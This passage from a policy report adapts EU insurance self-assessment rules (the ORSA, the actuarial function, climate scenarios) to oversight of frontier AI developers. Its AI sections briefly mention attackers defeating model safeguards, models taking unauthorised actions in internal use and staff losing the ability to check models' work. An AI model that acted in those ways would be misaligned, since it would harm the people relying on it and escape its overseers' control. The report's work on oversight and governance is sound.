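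Todd's formal forecasts are a small sample. Three outcomes fell within the stated range and two were far above it, which would be weak evidence of bias if most other forecasters had not also guessed too low. Todd also scored these forecasts, though anyone can check the published benchmark scores.

Other forecasters have done better over shorter periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. But on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. For a board worried about catastrophic risk, the miss on Cybench matters more than the success in mathematics, so the actuarial function should report results separately for each danger instead of averaging them.

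It should also define in advance what will count as a correct forecast, because a company defending a launch could exploit ambiguity. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster had predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. The forecaster at first thought events had clearly refuted the prediction, then found the case more ambiguous.

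#### Whether safeguards justify a release

The actuary's opinion on underwriting is the closest insurance equivalent to a review of an AI model's safeguards. An actuary says whether premiums are enough for the risks the company is taking on, and an AI reviewer would say whether the safeguards are enough for what the model can do. The reviewer would need to know how long skilled attackers took to get past each safeguard and whether one technique defeats several at once. If a developer relies on a cloud provider to spot misuse, the reviewer would also ask, much as an actuary does about reinsurance, whether the outside protection will still work when many things go wrong together.

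The opinion should set out alternatives, as EIOPA expects of actuaries. For instance, the developer might release the model only to vetted users or without its most dangerous tools. The board or the executives would still decide, but they would have a written technical opinion from people who did not build the model.

### What AI lacks

Article 48 requires the people who carry out the actuarial function to know actuarial and financial mathematics and to have relevant experience with professional standards. Lawmakers could require this because the profession already existed. The Actuarial Association of Europe has 38 member bodies in 37 countries, representing about 30,000 actuaries, according to its *Addendum to AAE consultation comments to the European Commission Consultation* (2025). Professional bodies typically set exams and standards, and can discipline members who break them. This also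 gives actuaries some protection, because when a chief executive asks for a lower estimate, they can answer that signing it would put their qualification at risk.

Someone who approves a weak test at an AI company may lose the respect of colleagues, but has no professional licence that could be revoked. Staff also have no agreed standard to cite against a manager. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes a notable lack of stable scientific consensus, and says that new AI safety practices often fit badly with established risk management or may even undermine it. A professional body that tried to write standards now would have trouble knowing what to put in them.

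Hiring eminent AI researchers would only partly help, because people who know how to build these systems can still be poor judges of what the systems will soon do. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading conferences. Their median estimate was that AI would first solve a mathematics problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-found solution to one of those problems in September 2026.

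AI also lacks a long record of losses. A motor insurer sees thousands of claims a year and can soon tell whether its estimates are accurate. Suppose a developer puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 per year and the true figure is 1 in 100. The probability of ten years without a catastrophe is 99% on the developer's figure and 90% on the true one, so getting through those years without one would barely help distinguish the two. The actuarial function would learn more from frequent events, such as successful attacks on safeguards or unauthorised actions by models during internal use. But even perfect predictions of those events would not show how often a small failure leads to a catastrophe.

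Actuaries are moving into AI, though not into this work. The Actuarial Association of Europe (2026) has proposed that sign-off by an insurer's actuarial function should count as human oversight of the insurer's own AI systems under the EU's AI Act. Actuaries know how to document assumptions and compare forecasts with results, so a developer could benefit from hiring some. But most have no experience of drawing out a model's hidden abilities or attacking its safeguards.

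### Can outside evaluators fill the gap?

Outside evaluators are organisations that test AI models they did not build. They have no launch target to meet. Their scarce specialists can work on several developers' models, much as a consulting actuary works for several insurers, and can therefore make comparisons that a single company cannot easily make. When evaluators publish their methods, others can criticise and improve them, which could lead to professional standards.

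Unless a law provides otherwise, the developer decides which version of a model an outside evaluator sees, for how long and with which safeguards switched off. A private evaluator that depends on the developer for fees or future access also has a reason to soften its criticism. The science of evaluation is immature, and independence does not fix a test that measures the wrong thing. An insurer that hires an outside actuary gets someone with a recognised qualification who works to known standards, whereas a developer and the readers of an evaluator's report have to judge the evaluator's competence for themselves.

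The objections are strong enough that an evaluator's approval should not settle whether a release is safe. They matter less for narrower tasks, such as repeating a test, looking for training data that contains the answers, or trying to break a safeguard. An outsider with adequate access can already do these, and finding a failure is useful even if a pass proves little. Scoring old forecasts is easier still, because it needs only dated predictions and a record of what happened. A developer could therefore have an outsider start on it before a profession exists for this work.

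## Carrying out an ORSA, step by step

An insurer with a risk management function and actuaries to check the main estimates can carry out its Own Risk and Solvency Assessment (ORSA). People across the company contribute. The actuaries supply claims estimates, the investment managers report the company's investments, and the sales managers explain what they plan to sell.

### The questions an insurer must answer

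Article 45 of the European Union's 2009 directive requires the ORSA to answer at least three questions:

- How much capital does the company need overall, given its own risks, the risk tolerance limits its board has approved and its business strategy?
- Will the company meet its capital requirements and the rules on technical provisions continuously, and not just on the day it does the calculation?
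- How far do the company's risks differ from the assumptions behind its Solvency Capital Requirement (SCR)?

The directive gives little detail on how to carry out the ORSA's three assessments. EIOPA's *Final Report on Public Consultation No. 14/017* (2015) adds 20 guidelines and a longer explanatory text. National supervisors must either follow the guidelines or tell EIOPA why they don't. EIOPA gives companies a fair amount of freedom in estimating their overall solvency needs, because the estimate is meant to reflect the company's own view. It has firmer expectations about how companies check their compliance and compare their risks with the SCR's assumptions.

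Under Article 45(7), the ORSA "shall not serve to calculate a capital requirement". If an insurer with an SCR of €100 million concludes that it needs €115 million, its legal requirement is still €100 million unless the supervisor imposes a capital add-on.

This rule gives staff less reason to understate risks. If the company's own estimate became its legal minimum, the people working on it would know that each extra risk they found would cost the company money. They may still be tempted to understate risks because the supervisor reads the result. The International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS) sets global standards for insurance supervision. Its *Thematic note on how to build a risk-based solvency (RBS) regime* (2026) lists trust among the difficulties of introducing an ORSA. Insurers have to believe that they can disclose their worries about the future without the supervisor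 punishing them.

### The policy and the board's instructions

The process starts with a written ORSA policy, which the board must approve. EIOPA expects it to describe the procedures, the data quality standards, and the link between the company's risks, its limits and its capital needs. The policy also sets out how often the company will run stress tests and repeat the whole assessment, with reasons, and which circumstances would trigger an extra ORSA. Writing down these triggers in advance makes it harder for the company to decide, after a bad quarter, that nothing important has changed.

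The board then steers how staff perform the assessment and challenges the results, as EIOPA expects. It also needs to set clear limits. The IAIS gives examples such as a minimum solvency ratio, a maximum loss from a single catastrophe, or a buffer large enough that the insurer still meets its capital requirement after a 1-in-20-year event. It also gives qualitative examples, such as having no appetite for internal fraud, but these are less useful to a reviewer because they include no figure to compare with the results.

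This example uses a hypothetical home insurer, larger than the insurer in the earlier sections. It has own funds of €160 million and an SCR of €100 million under the standard formula, so its solvency ratio is 160%. Its board has set a minimum ratio of 120% and wants the company to stay above it even after a repeat of the worst storm in the past 50 years. The board also asks staff to look closely at cyber insurance, which the company recently began selling to small businesses.

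### Finding the risks

The insurer next identifies all its material risks, meaning those large enough to affect its finances or decisions. Article 45 requires it to consider both the short and long term. It must include risks that the SCR leaves out and risks that can't be expressed in money, such as damage to its reputation or a bad strategy. EIOPA also expects the assessment to cover weaknesses in the insurer's own governance.

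For each risk, the insurer decides whether to hold capital against it, reduce it in some other way, or both. Capital would do little for an insurer whose customers are leaving because it has a reputation for refusing valid claims. That insurer would do better to track complaints and check a sample of its refusals. EIOPA accepts judgement where calculation isn't possible, but the insurer must explain its reasoning. It can't leave out a material risk just because it has no number for it.

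The home insurer's list includes storms, falling bond prices, the failure of a reinsurer and the loss of the website where it makes most of its sales. It also includes the new cyber policies. Many of the policyholders use the same software, so a single flaw could lead hundreds of them to claim in the same week. In this example, the standard formula does not account for that risk.

Staff must therefore compare the company's risks with the formula's assumptions, which EIOPA has published. They can start with a qualitative review and stop there if the differences clearly don't matter. Otherwise they have to measure the differences. The comparison covers risks that the formula omits, overstates or understates. For instance, the formula covers storms, but the home insurer should still check whether its customers live in more exposed places than the formula assumes.

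If a difference is significant, the company can reduce the risk, for example by limiting how many of its cyber insurance customers use the same software. It can also develop an internal model or, where the law allows, apply to use its own parameters in the standard formula.

### Putting a figure on capital needs

EIOPA accepts ORSA methods ranging from simple stress tests to full economic models, and these models do not have to meet the conditions for an internal model that calculates the SCR. In the 2014 consultation, some respondents worried that the ORSA could overburden small and medium-sized insurers. EIOPA replied that, for those with simple risks, it did not intend the assessment of overall needs to be more complex than the SCR calculation.

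The home insurer uses a scenario. It has 1,000 cyber customers and assumes that one software flaw affects 300 of them, each with a claim of €50,000. That comes to €15 million, which it adds to its SCR:

100 + 15 = €115 million

160 / 115 ≈ 139%

The company calculates that it has less capital to spare than the official ratio of 160% suggests. But the figure of 300 customers is little more than an informed guess. The company would need €110 million if the flaw affected 200 customers and €125 million if it affected 500, so the ratio could be anywhere from 128% to 145%. EIOPA allows insurers to give a range, which would be more honest here than a single figure.

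Adding the two amounts also assumes that the cyber disaster happens in the same year as the losses behind the SCR. If the company instead treated the two as unrelated and combined them in the way the standard formula combines risks, with a correlation of zero, its needs would be

√(100² + 15²) ≈ €101 million

and the ratio would be 158%. Insurers may choose their own correlations in the ORSA, so this one assumption determines whether the cyber policies take 2 percentage points off the ratio or 21. The home insurer has too few cyber claims to estimate a correlation, which makes simple addition a reasonable and cautious choice. But the directors should know that their staff made a choice, and what the alternative would have shown.

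An insurer may also value its assets and liabilities in its own way, such as by discounting distant claims at a lower interest rate than the official one. It must then explain why its method suits the business better and estimate how much difference it makes. EIOPA allows this only for assessing the insurer's overall needs. The insurer must use the Solvency II valuation to check whether it will comply with the capital rules.

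EIOPA warns that subtracting the SCR from the company's own estimate is unlikely to show how badly the SCR fits. The insurer may have used a higher confidence level to keep a good credit rating, looked further ahead than one year, or assumed that managers would act to limit the damage. The home insurer's €15 million gap has a single known cause only because the example is simple.

### Projecting the plan

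The SCR covers one year, but the ORSA must cover at least the company's business planning period, which is often three to five years. Staff project the balance sheet, own funds and SCR for each year of the plan, and the actuarial function advises them on the technical provisions.

The projection has to cover the composition of own funds as well as their amount. A subordinated loan that counts towards own funds today may fall due in the second year, and the insurer will then have to replace it. EIOPA expects the insurer to consider whether investors would be willing to supply new capital at that time, and whether other insurers would also be seeking it.

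The home insurer has no such loans. It plans to stay the same size and pay out its profits as dividends, so the projection shows own funds of €160 million and an SCR of €100 million every year. If it instead planned to sell more policies and its SCR grew by 5% a year, after three years the SCR would be about €116 million and the ratio would fall to 138%, even if nothing went wrong. A board that looked only at today's ratio could approve that plan without noticing how much spare capital it would use.

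### Stress tests and reverse stress tests

A stress test calculates what a specified bad event would do to the company. The home insurer's staff take the worst storm of the past 50 years and work out what it would cost at today's rebuilding prices. After existing reinsurance, the loss is €50 million. The storm also raises the SCR to €105 million, because the company would have many more unsettled claims that could turn out to cost more than expected. The ratio becomes

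(160 − 50) / 105 ≈ 105%

The company would still meet its legal requirement, but it would be well below the board's limit of 120%.

Two invented insurers in the IAIS note show how misleading the current ratio can be. A small motor and property insurer has a ratio of 180%, above its target of 150%, but a claims shock reduces it to 90%. A life insurer has a ratio of 145%, below its target of 160%, and an interest rate shock reduces it only to 120%. Although the life insurer starts with the lower ratio, it is the only one that still meets its requirement after the shock.

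The home insurer's managers now look for a remedy. A reinsurer offers to pay half the cost of such a storm, up to €25 million, for a premium of €3 million. Assuming that the stressed SCR stays at €105 million, the ratio would be

(160 − 3 − 25) / 105 ≈ 126%

This is back above the limit. The table shows the results in millions of euros. The company's own needs include €15 million for cyber risk.

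| Situation | Own funds | SCR | Ratio to SCR | Own needs | Ratio to own needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 160 | 100 | 160% | 115 | 139% |
| Storm | 110 | 105 | 105% | 120 | 92% |
| Storm, with new reinsurance | 132 | 105 | 126% | 120 | 110% |
| Storm, but the new reinsurer fails to pay | 107 | 105 | 102% | 120 | 89% |

Without the new reinsurance, the storm would leave the company with enough capital to meet the legal requirement but less than the company estimates it needs. If the new reinsurer failed to pay, the company would be slightly worse off than if it had bought nothing. EIOPA requires insurers to consider whether a planned remedy would work in the conditions that made it necessary. The same storm would probably hit many of the reinsurer's other customers, so the home insurer should check the reinsurer's finances before relying on the 126%.

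A reverse stress test starts from failure and works back to the events that would cause it. The board first has to decide what counts as failure. The home insurer's board chooses the point at which own funds fall to the original SCR of €100 million. The company would still be solvent, but it would have no margin left. Without the new reinsurance, this would take a loss of

160 − 100 = €60 million

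That is only €10 million more than the storm in the stress test. If the SCR also rose to €105 million, a loss of €55 million would leave the company with no margin.

Staff then look for events that could cost €60 million. A storm 20% more expensive than the worst of the past 50 years would be enough. So would a repeat of the worst storm in the same year as a software flaw that affected 200 cyber customers. Staff missed this combination in the ordinary stress test because they tested the storm on its own. With the new reinsurance, the company would pay a €3 million premium and recover €25 million, so a storm would have to cost €82 million to bring own funds down to €100 million.

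Staff can run a reverse stress test without knowing the probability of failure, which makes it useful for risks with little data. It also relies heavily on judgement, because staff with enough imagination can always find events that would ruin the company, and someone has to decide which of them are plausible enough to act on.

### Board challenge and sign-off

The results go to the board before the company treats them as final. The home insurer's directors might ask why the cyber scenario stops at 300 customers, or whether the reinsurer would offer the same terms again after a bad storm. EIOPA expects directors to challenge the assumptions behind the SCR as well as the staff's own work, and to tell managers what to do if particular risks materialise. The board also approves a capital plan, with alternatives in case conditions are worse than expected.

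The IAIS note gives an example of how an insurer can organise the review and approval of its ORSA:

1. The risk management function runs the process, together with others such as the compliance and actuarial functions.
2. The head of the actuarial function can independently validate the results and give an opinion on whether the company's internal capital targets are adequate.
3. The Risk Management Committee reviews and challenges the results.
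4. The Risk Committee and the board receive the results and approve the internal capital targets.
5. The chief risk officer approves the final ORSA report.
6. Internal audit gives an opinion on the processes and procedures that the company followed.

In the validation step, as in the validation of technical provisions, the head of the actuarial function may end up checking their own staff's work. Someone who had no part in the calculations should validate them instead.

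The order is also slightly odd, because the chief risk officer approves the report after the board has seen the results. Presumably the officer confirms that the final document matches what the board saw and decided. This approval shouldn't let the officer change the conclusions, because under EIOPA's guidelines the board approves both the process and the results.

### Records and reports

EIOPA expects an insurer to have at least four documents: the ORSA policy, a record of each ORSA, an internal report and a report for the supervisor. The record can refer to existing documents, and the insurer can send the supervisor the internal report instead of writing a separate one if it is detailed enough.

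The record is the most demanding of the four because a qualified outsider must be able to evaluate the assessment from it. It includes the analysis of each risk, the assumptions and the reasons for them, the stress tests and an explanation of how staff dealt with uncertain data. It also gives the company's capital needs over one year and a longer period, and any planned actions. The home insurer's staff should record where the figure of 300 customers came from and why they added the €15 million in full.

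The record must also show how the board challenged the ORSA. If the minutes record only that the board "noted" it, a reviewer can't tell whether the directors understood it. It would be more useful to record that a director asked for the cyber scenario to be run with 500 customers, and what the board did when it saw the result.

Once the board has approved the results, the company shares them with the relevant staff in enough detail for them to act. Article 45 also requires the company to inform the supervisor of the results of every ORSA. The IAIS suggests that supervisors could ask for the report with tracked changes from the previous year, so that they can see which risks or assumptions are new. Tracked changes would also show whether a company had mostly reused the previous year's report.

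### Using the result

Insurers must take the ORSA into account in strategic decisions, and EIOPA expects them to use it in at least capital management, business planning and product design. In EIOPA's view, an insurer does not comply just by producing a report or filling in templates.

In the example, the board buys the reinsurance and tells managers to stop selling cyber policies to users of one popular software package until the company can limit its losses. It also decides not to pay a special dividend that some shareholders had asked for. An outsider can trace each decision to a figure in the ORSA.

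The board has to take the assessment into account before it makes decisions. When an insurer considers a major change, it must work out how that change would affect its risks, its own needs and its capital requirements. It can often do this by adjusting the last ORSA rather than repeating the whole process. If the home insurer wanted to double its cyber business, for instance, staff could rerun the scenario with 600 affected customers. The company's own needs would rise to €130 million, and the ratio to those needs would fall to 123%.

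However, the company has to carry out a new ORSA after a significant change in its risks, without waiting for the next regular one. EIOPA's examples of changes that may trigger one include starting a new line of business, transferring a portfolio of policies to another insurer and making major changes to risk tolerance limits, reinsurance or the mix of assets. Events outside the company can also trigger one. The home insurer should have done a new ORSA when it started selling cyber cover, unless the new business was too small to change its risks significantly.

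An insurance group must also assess itself as a whole. It must consider whether trouble in one company could spread to the others, and whether it could move capital from one subsidiary to another that needed it. If the supervisor agrees, the group can cover several of its companies in a single document, but it must explain how each company's board took part.

### The rules from 30 January 2027

The 2009 directive required insurers to carry out an ORSA "regularly" and after any significant change in their risks. Under EIOPA's guidelines, "regularly" meant at least once a year. The European Union's 2025 amendments to Article 45 make the annual assessment a legal requirement from 30 January 2027 and keep the duty to do a new one after a significant change.

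Small and non-complex insurers will have to do a regular ORSA only every two years. A company that meets the criteria notifies its supervisor, which has a limited time to object. The supervisor can later withdraw the lighter treatment if it has serious concerns, for instance that the company may breach its SCR or has an ineffective system of governance. The two-year cycle will save stable companies some work, but it relies on them to recognise a significant change when one happens. A small insurer that began selling cyber cover and didn't consider that a significant change could go almost two years without assessing the risk.

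The revised article also requires insurers to analyse the state of the economy and how it might develop. If the supervisor asks, they must also consider macroprudential risks, which are risks to the whole financial system. These can arise when many insurers own the same assets or respond to a shock in the same way. For example, the home insurer might plan to sell bonds to pay for storm damage, but bond prices could fall if every other insurer did the same. A single company can't easily discover this from its own records, so supervisors will combine the results from the insurers they asked and tell them what to include in future assessments. Under a new Article 45a, insurers with material exposure to climate change will also have to analyse long-term climate scenarios.

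### Shorter guidelines

The guidance on the ORSA is likely to get shorter, even though the law on it is growing. The consultation on deleting guidelines, mentioned in the section on the actuarial function, began on 15 April 2026. EIOPA (2026) proposed to shorten 13 sets of guidelines, including those on the ORSA and governance, as part of an effort to cut its guidelines by at least 25% where possible. EIOPA said it had found no major gaps that needed new guidelines immediately.

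Some deletions would be harmless, such as removing the guideline that requires an annual ORSA once the directive itself requires one. Deleting the guidance on board challenge or reverse stress tests would matter more, because the 2009 text of Article 45 mentions neither.

The Actuarial Association of Europe's reply to the consultation, *Public consultation on the proposal for shortening EIOPA Guidelines under Solvency II* (2026), supports removing guidelines that merely repeat the law, but warns that good supervisory practice could erode as staff leave and people forget what the guidelines said. It does not comment specifically on the ORSA guidelines.

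In the 2014 consultation, respondents objected that the draft ORSA guidelines on documentation and stress tests went beyond what the law required. EIOPA answered that companies can't plan for the future without analysing possible scenarios, including very unfavourable ones. Twelve years later, the industry responded cautiously to EIOPA's proposal to shorten the guidelines. In *Public consultation on the proposal for shortening EIOPA Guidelines under Solvency II* (2026), Insurance Europe, the federation of national insurance associations, supported simplification but argued that deleting a guideline saves companies little if the underlying duty remains. It said companies might even face extra costs, because they would have to review their internal policies and work out for themselves what supervisors expect, and that small companies and new entrants would find this hardest. On the ORSA, the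 federation asked EIOPA to keep the link with strategic decisions clear and to focus on substance.

Both replies come from groups with an interest in the outcome. Insurers have already paid to comply with the existing guidelines, and actuaries earn part of their living by applying them. But they are probably right that shorter guidelines won't necessarily mean less work. Insurers would still have to justify their stress tests to a supervisor, so removing the text that describes a good stress test would help them little.

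The consultation closed on 8 July. A week later EIOPA published its last package of instruments under the Solvency II review, but XBRL International's *EIOPA completes Solvency II Review mandate* (2026) does not list the ORSA guidelines among them. On 29 September the Spanish trade publication Inese reported in *Eiopa avanza en la reducción de cargas administrativas para el seguro* that EIOPA had revised 25 sets of guidelines and shortened them by about a third, but did not name them. Neither report shows which ORSA guidelines will survive, so an insurer preparing its 2027 assessment should check EIOPA's current text before relying on the 2015 version.

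## Assessing risks with little data: climate scenarios in the ORSA

The home insurer in the worked example had records of past storms but none of software flaws, so its staff had to guess how many cyber customers one flaw would affect. Insurers call a new or fast-changing risk an "emerging risk" when nobody can estimate its likelihood and cost with confidence. Climate change is one such risk, and EU law now gives insurers specific instructions for assessing it. The instructions matter for frontier developers because they have even fewer past losses to learn from.

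### Why capital formulas miss new risks

Regulators set the charges in a capital formula largely based on past data, such as how far shares have fallen or how much storms have cost. Hausruckinger and Hanika (2026), in *Emerging Risks in EU and U.S. Insurance Regulation*, argue that this limits how well any formula can address an emerging risk, because past data contain too little information about it.

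Past claims can greatly understate future ones even when a familiar risk is merely growing. Suppose a property insurer's flood claims rise by 3% a year, after adjusting for inflation and the size of its business. Its average annual claims over the past 20 years will be about 26% below what it should expect next year. In 30 years, expected claims will be 2.4 times today's. An actuary who spots the trend can correct for it, at least in the short run, but nobody can fit a trend to a type of loss that has never happened.

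As of 2025, the standard formula had no separate module for cyber risk. Hausruckinger and Hanika cite research showing that the formula tends to understate this risk, especially for insurers with few cyber policies. The formula doesn't allow enough for extreme losses or for single events that hit many customers.

Regulators are slow to update capital formulas. EIOPA has proposed that insurers hold capital against the full value of any crypto-assets they own, but some insurers treat them as a type of share and assume a fall of only 49%. The 2025 amendments allow the European Commission to change this rule but left it as it was. In the United States, regulators added a category for hurricanes and earthquakes to the capital formula for property insurers in 2017, 25 years after Hurricane Andrew. An insurer with an internal model can react sooner, but it still has to find data.

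Hausruckinger and Hanika conclude that emerging risks are better handled in the ORSA and through supervision of the insurance sector as a whole. An ORSA already covers unquantified risks and periods longer than a year, and the company can revise it without a change in the law. In its 2025 directive, the European Union gives the similar reason that climate risks are hard to quantify and take longer to appear than the one year the SCR covers.

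An ORSA doesn't supply the missing knowledge, and managers may not look very hard for it, because preparing for a distant threat costs money now and the benefit may come after they have left. Hausruckinger and Hanika therefore think supervisors may need to spell out what they expect, since some insurers treat the ORSA as a compliance exercise. EIOPA has tried to do so for climate change.

### From a few climate scenarios to most large insurers

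EIOPA's *Opinion on the supervision of the use of climate change risk scenarios* (2021) began with a survey in which national supervisors in 30 countries examined the ORSAs of 1,682 insurers, about three quarters of those under Solvency II. At most 13% referred to climate scenarios, including some that only discussed climate risk in words. Many insurers acknowledged the risk in general terms without working out what it meant for them.

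Some insurers said reinsurance made the risk immaterial. Others pointed to a lack of data, the large number of factors, or the mismatch between the timescale of climate change and a three-to-five-year plan. Most of those that did quantify the risk took an ordinary storm or flood and made it more severe. One of the few to start from a climate scenario used a high-emissions pathway from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, and assumed flood losses would rise by 38%.

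EIOPA's opinion, published on 19 April 2021, told national supervisors what to expect from insurers. Where climate risk is material, an insurer should normally test at least two long-term scenarios, one with warming below 2°C and one with warming above 2°C. The two scenarios can expose different weaknesses. Keeping warming low may require carbon taxes and other rapid changes that reduce the value of some investments. EIOPA calls this transition risk. Higher warming brings more physical risk, such as floods, storms and rising seas.

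For the home insurer, the hotter scenario might assume that by 2050 the storm in its stress test costs 50% more, so that the loss rises from €50 million to €75 million. Suppose it still has today's balance sheet and the extra reinsurance, which costs €3 million and pays out €25 million. Its solvency ratio after the storm would be

(160 − 3 − 75 + 25) / 105 ≈ 102%

If reinsurers no longer offered the extra cover, the ratio would be

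(160 − 75) / 105 ≈ 81%

and the company would breach its SCR. In the cooler scenario, a carbon tax might cut the value of €60 million of energy company bonds by a fifth. That €12 million loss would take the ratio from 160% to 148%.

These figures show that the company's plan depends on reinsurance it may not always be able to buy, and they give the board reason to hesitate before insuring many more homes on the same stretch of coast. EIOPA warned insurers not to dismiss physical risks just because they currently have reinsurance. The figures are not a forecast for 2050, when the company will have a different balance sheet.

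The opinion suggested looking as far as 80 years ahead. For these long-term scenarios, it allowed less precise calculations and less frequent updates than in the rest of the ORSA. Insurers with no experience could start with a mostly qualitative analysis. An insurer that considered its climate risk immaterial did not have to run the scenarios, but had to explain how it reached that conclusion.

The industry had objected to parts of the draft. Insurance Europe's *Insurers warn EIOPA against prescriptiveness in ORSA climate risk requirements* argued that each insurer should decide whether to run such an analysis, because its situation and location matter. AMICE (2021), which represents mutual insurers, wanted climate science to identify the specific threats to insurance, since the effects differ between regions and types of damage. Both were right that local differences matter, but leaving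 the decision to insurers had led to the 13% figure.

Respondents also had many comments on how to build the scenarios, so EIOPA ran a pilot exercise and then, in August 2022, published separate, optional guidance called *Application guidance on climate change materiality assessments and climate change scenarios* (EIOPA, 2022). To reduce the cost for smaller insurers, it includes case studies that follow mock life and non-life companies through each step.

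EIOPA checked on progress in 2024 and published the results the following July in its *Public statement on the monitoring exercise on the use of climate change* (2025). Most insurers in the sample now included climate scenarios in their ORSAs and considered both physical and transition risks. Many used quantitative methods, and a growing number linked their scenario results to specific management actions.

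The sample covered about 85% of the market but only about 26% of insurers, so it is weak evidence about small companies. "Most" could mean any share over half. If just over half the sample used scenarios and no insurer outside it did, the share of all insurers would be just above 13%. The true share is probably much higher, but the statement doesn't include it.

Hausruckinger and Hanika treat the improvement as evidence that detailed guidance works. The guidance probably helped, but the Commission had also proposed in 2021 to make the analysis compulsory, so insurers had another reason to start.

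EIOPA also found several gaps:

- **Data:** Many insurers struggled to get reliable, detailed data on their exposures, and some fell back on simplified methods or qualitative assumptions.
- **Methods:** Countries with comparable exposures reached different conclusions about whether the risk was material. Differences in insurers' risks did not seem to explain this fully, so some insurers may have used different thresholds or simply tried less hard.
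- **Time horizons:** Many insurers still found it difficult to look beyond the usual ORSA period.
- **Decisions:** In some parts of the market, even material climate risks had little influence on strategy and capital planning.

The last gap is the most worrying, because a scenario that changes no decisions is of little use to policyholders.

### What Article 45a requires

The European Union's 2025 amendments turn the main parts of the opinion into binding law from 30 January 2027. Under the new Article 45a:

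- Every insurer must assess whether it has any material exposure to climate change risks, and demonstrate the result in its ORSA.
- An insurer with material exposure must specify at least two long-term scenarios. Global warming stays below 2°C in one and is significantly higher than 2°C in the other.
- It must analyse the effects of these scenarios on its business at regular intervals that suit its risks, and at least every three years.
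- It must review the scenarios at least every three years and update them where necessary, taking into account how well its earlier tools and principles performed.
- Small and non-complex insurers do not have to specify or analyse scenarios, but must still assess whether their exposure is material.

The article does not define "long-term" or "significantly higher", so an insurer has to choose the number of years and the amount of warming in the hotter scenario. It could reasonably choose 3°C, since Ainger (2026) reported in October, in *EU Wants Countries to Draw Up Plans to Deal With Warming of 3C*, that the EU would propose making member states prepare for that much warming.

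Insurers will also have to start without some of the detailed rules they expected. EIOPA was due to draft technical standards on managing sustainability risks by 29 January 2026, including minimum standards for measuring them. EIOPA's *Q&A 3630* (2026) describes these standards as deprioritised. The standards come under Article 44, so the delay does not postpone the duties in Article 45a, but it may well prolong the differences in method that the monitoring exercise found.

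Climate change is the only emerging risk with a scenario requirement like this. The amended directive requires ORSAs to consider pandemics and other mass-scale events, and adds cybersecurity to the rules on operational risk, but does not prescribe scenarios for either. Hausruckinger and Hanika suggest that the focus on climate may partly reflect the EU's political priorities. The directive doesn't mention AI, though EIOPA has separately told insurers to cover in their ORSAs any material risks from their own use of AI.

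### A contrasting pair for AI

An AI supervisor could likewise prescribe two scenarios. One natural way for them to differ is in how quickly AI takes over AI research, because that affects how long a developer has to prepare for each new generation of models. The supervisor would not have to assign either scenario a probability, which helps because estimates of the chance of catastrophe are so uncertain.

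Each scenario should bring its own dangers, as the climate scenarios do. If research automates quickly, models may improve faster than staff can test them, and staff may lose the ability to check the models' work. If it automates slowly, more companies have time to catch up, and attackers have longer to learn how to defeat safeguards. Competitive pressure may also lead the developer to cut its safety budget.

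In this invented example, the supervisor tracks the share of two-week research projects that a developer's models can complete without human help. The share is 10% at the start of 2027.

| Date | Slow scenario | Fast scenario | Planned response if slow | Planned response if fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 June 2027 | 13% | 25% | Retest safeguards against newly published attacks | Bring forward the security upgrade planned for 2028 and repeat the assessment monthly |
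| 31 December 2027 | 17% | 50% | Protect the safety budget from any fall in revenue | Require outside tests before staff can use a new model internally |
| 30 June 2028 | 22% | 85% | Plan for rivals releasing models with similar abilities | Pause training of more capable models until the board and supervisor have reviewed the assessment |

The dates and responses matter most, because without them the developer could describe two futures at length and carry on as before. They let a reviewer compare the actual share with the table on 30 June 2027 and check whether the company did what it had planned.

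The real figure will probably fall between the two scenarios, so the board has to set the trigger in advance and should set it low. With a trigger of 18%, for instance, the developer would sometimes pay for a security upgrade sooner than necessary. But if it waited another six months and the fast scenario proved right, the share would have doubled from 25% to 50% by then.

The developer should not choose the test projects alone, because it could keep the share low by picking harder ones. An outside evaluator could hold a fixed set and add harder projects once the models can do nearly all of them.

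Either the supervisor or the developer could write the scenarios. A developer knows more about its own research, but has little reason to choose a future in which its plans look reckless. The supervisor would also find it hard to compare the answers if each developer wrote its own pair of scenarios. But if every developer prepared for the same two futures, they could all miss a third. Article 45a is a reasonable compromise. It requires one scenario with warming below 2°C and one with warming significantly above that, and leaves the rest to the insurer. An AI supervisor could go a little further and fix the exact pace and dates in both scenarios to make the answers comparable. It could then let each developer work out the consequences, and require each to add a scenario of its own.

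Two parts of Article 45a would need changing for AI developers. Frontier developers should not be able to skip the scenarios by declaring their exposure immaterial. The article also requires insurers to analyse the effect on their own business. Fast automation might be excellent for a developer's business, so the AI version would have to cover the effects on the public.

### Where climate is a poor guide

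Many insurers now use climate scenarios from the Network for Greening the Financial System, a group of central banks and supervisors that published its first set in June 2020. Scientists disagree about how much the world will warm, but they agree on how to measure temperature. AI has no comparable set of scenarios and no agreed scale for progress. Plausible measures include the share of completed research projects, the length of those projects, and the speed at which new models improve. Todd's review of past predictions also showed that experienced forecasters have misjudged AI progress badly. If insurers in similar countries reached different conclusions with shared scenarios available, AI developers would probably differ even more.

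Climate change also moves slowly enough for a review every three years. EIOPA allowed less frequent updates because short-term developments have little effect on long-term climate scenarios. Short-term developments matter much more for AI. In the invented fast scenario, the share rises from 10% to 85% in 18 months, so even an annual assessment could come too late. Developers would need to check the signs at least every quarter and repeat the assessment whenever one crossed its trigger.

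One advantage of AI's shorter timescales is that a developer can find out within months which scenario is closer to the truth. An insurer's current managers will never see how an 80-year scenario turns out. The duty to learn from earlier scenarios could therefore be more useful in AI than in insurance, provided someone keeps the old predictions and scores them against what happened.

EIOPA issued an opinion in April 2021, followed it with guidance, and then ran a monitoring exercise. The binding rule will come almost six years after the opinion. An AI supervisor that began now and took as long would have a binding rule in about 2032. It would do better to require a crude version of the analysis from the start, let developers begin with largely qualitative work, as EIOPA let insurers do, and improve the scenarios after each round.

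## Self-assessment rules in other countries and sectors

An AI supervisor that wanted to start with a crude self-assessment could learn from regulators who have adapted the ORSA or built something like it. Insurance supervisors outside the EU have kept most of the ORSA, though they differ on who must do it and how much freedom to allow. EU rules for banks, pension funds and online platforms differ more from the ORSA, mainly because they treat capital differently.

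### The world standard for insurers

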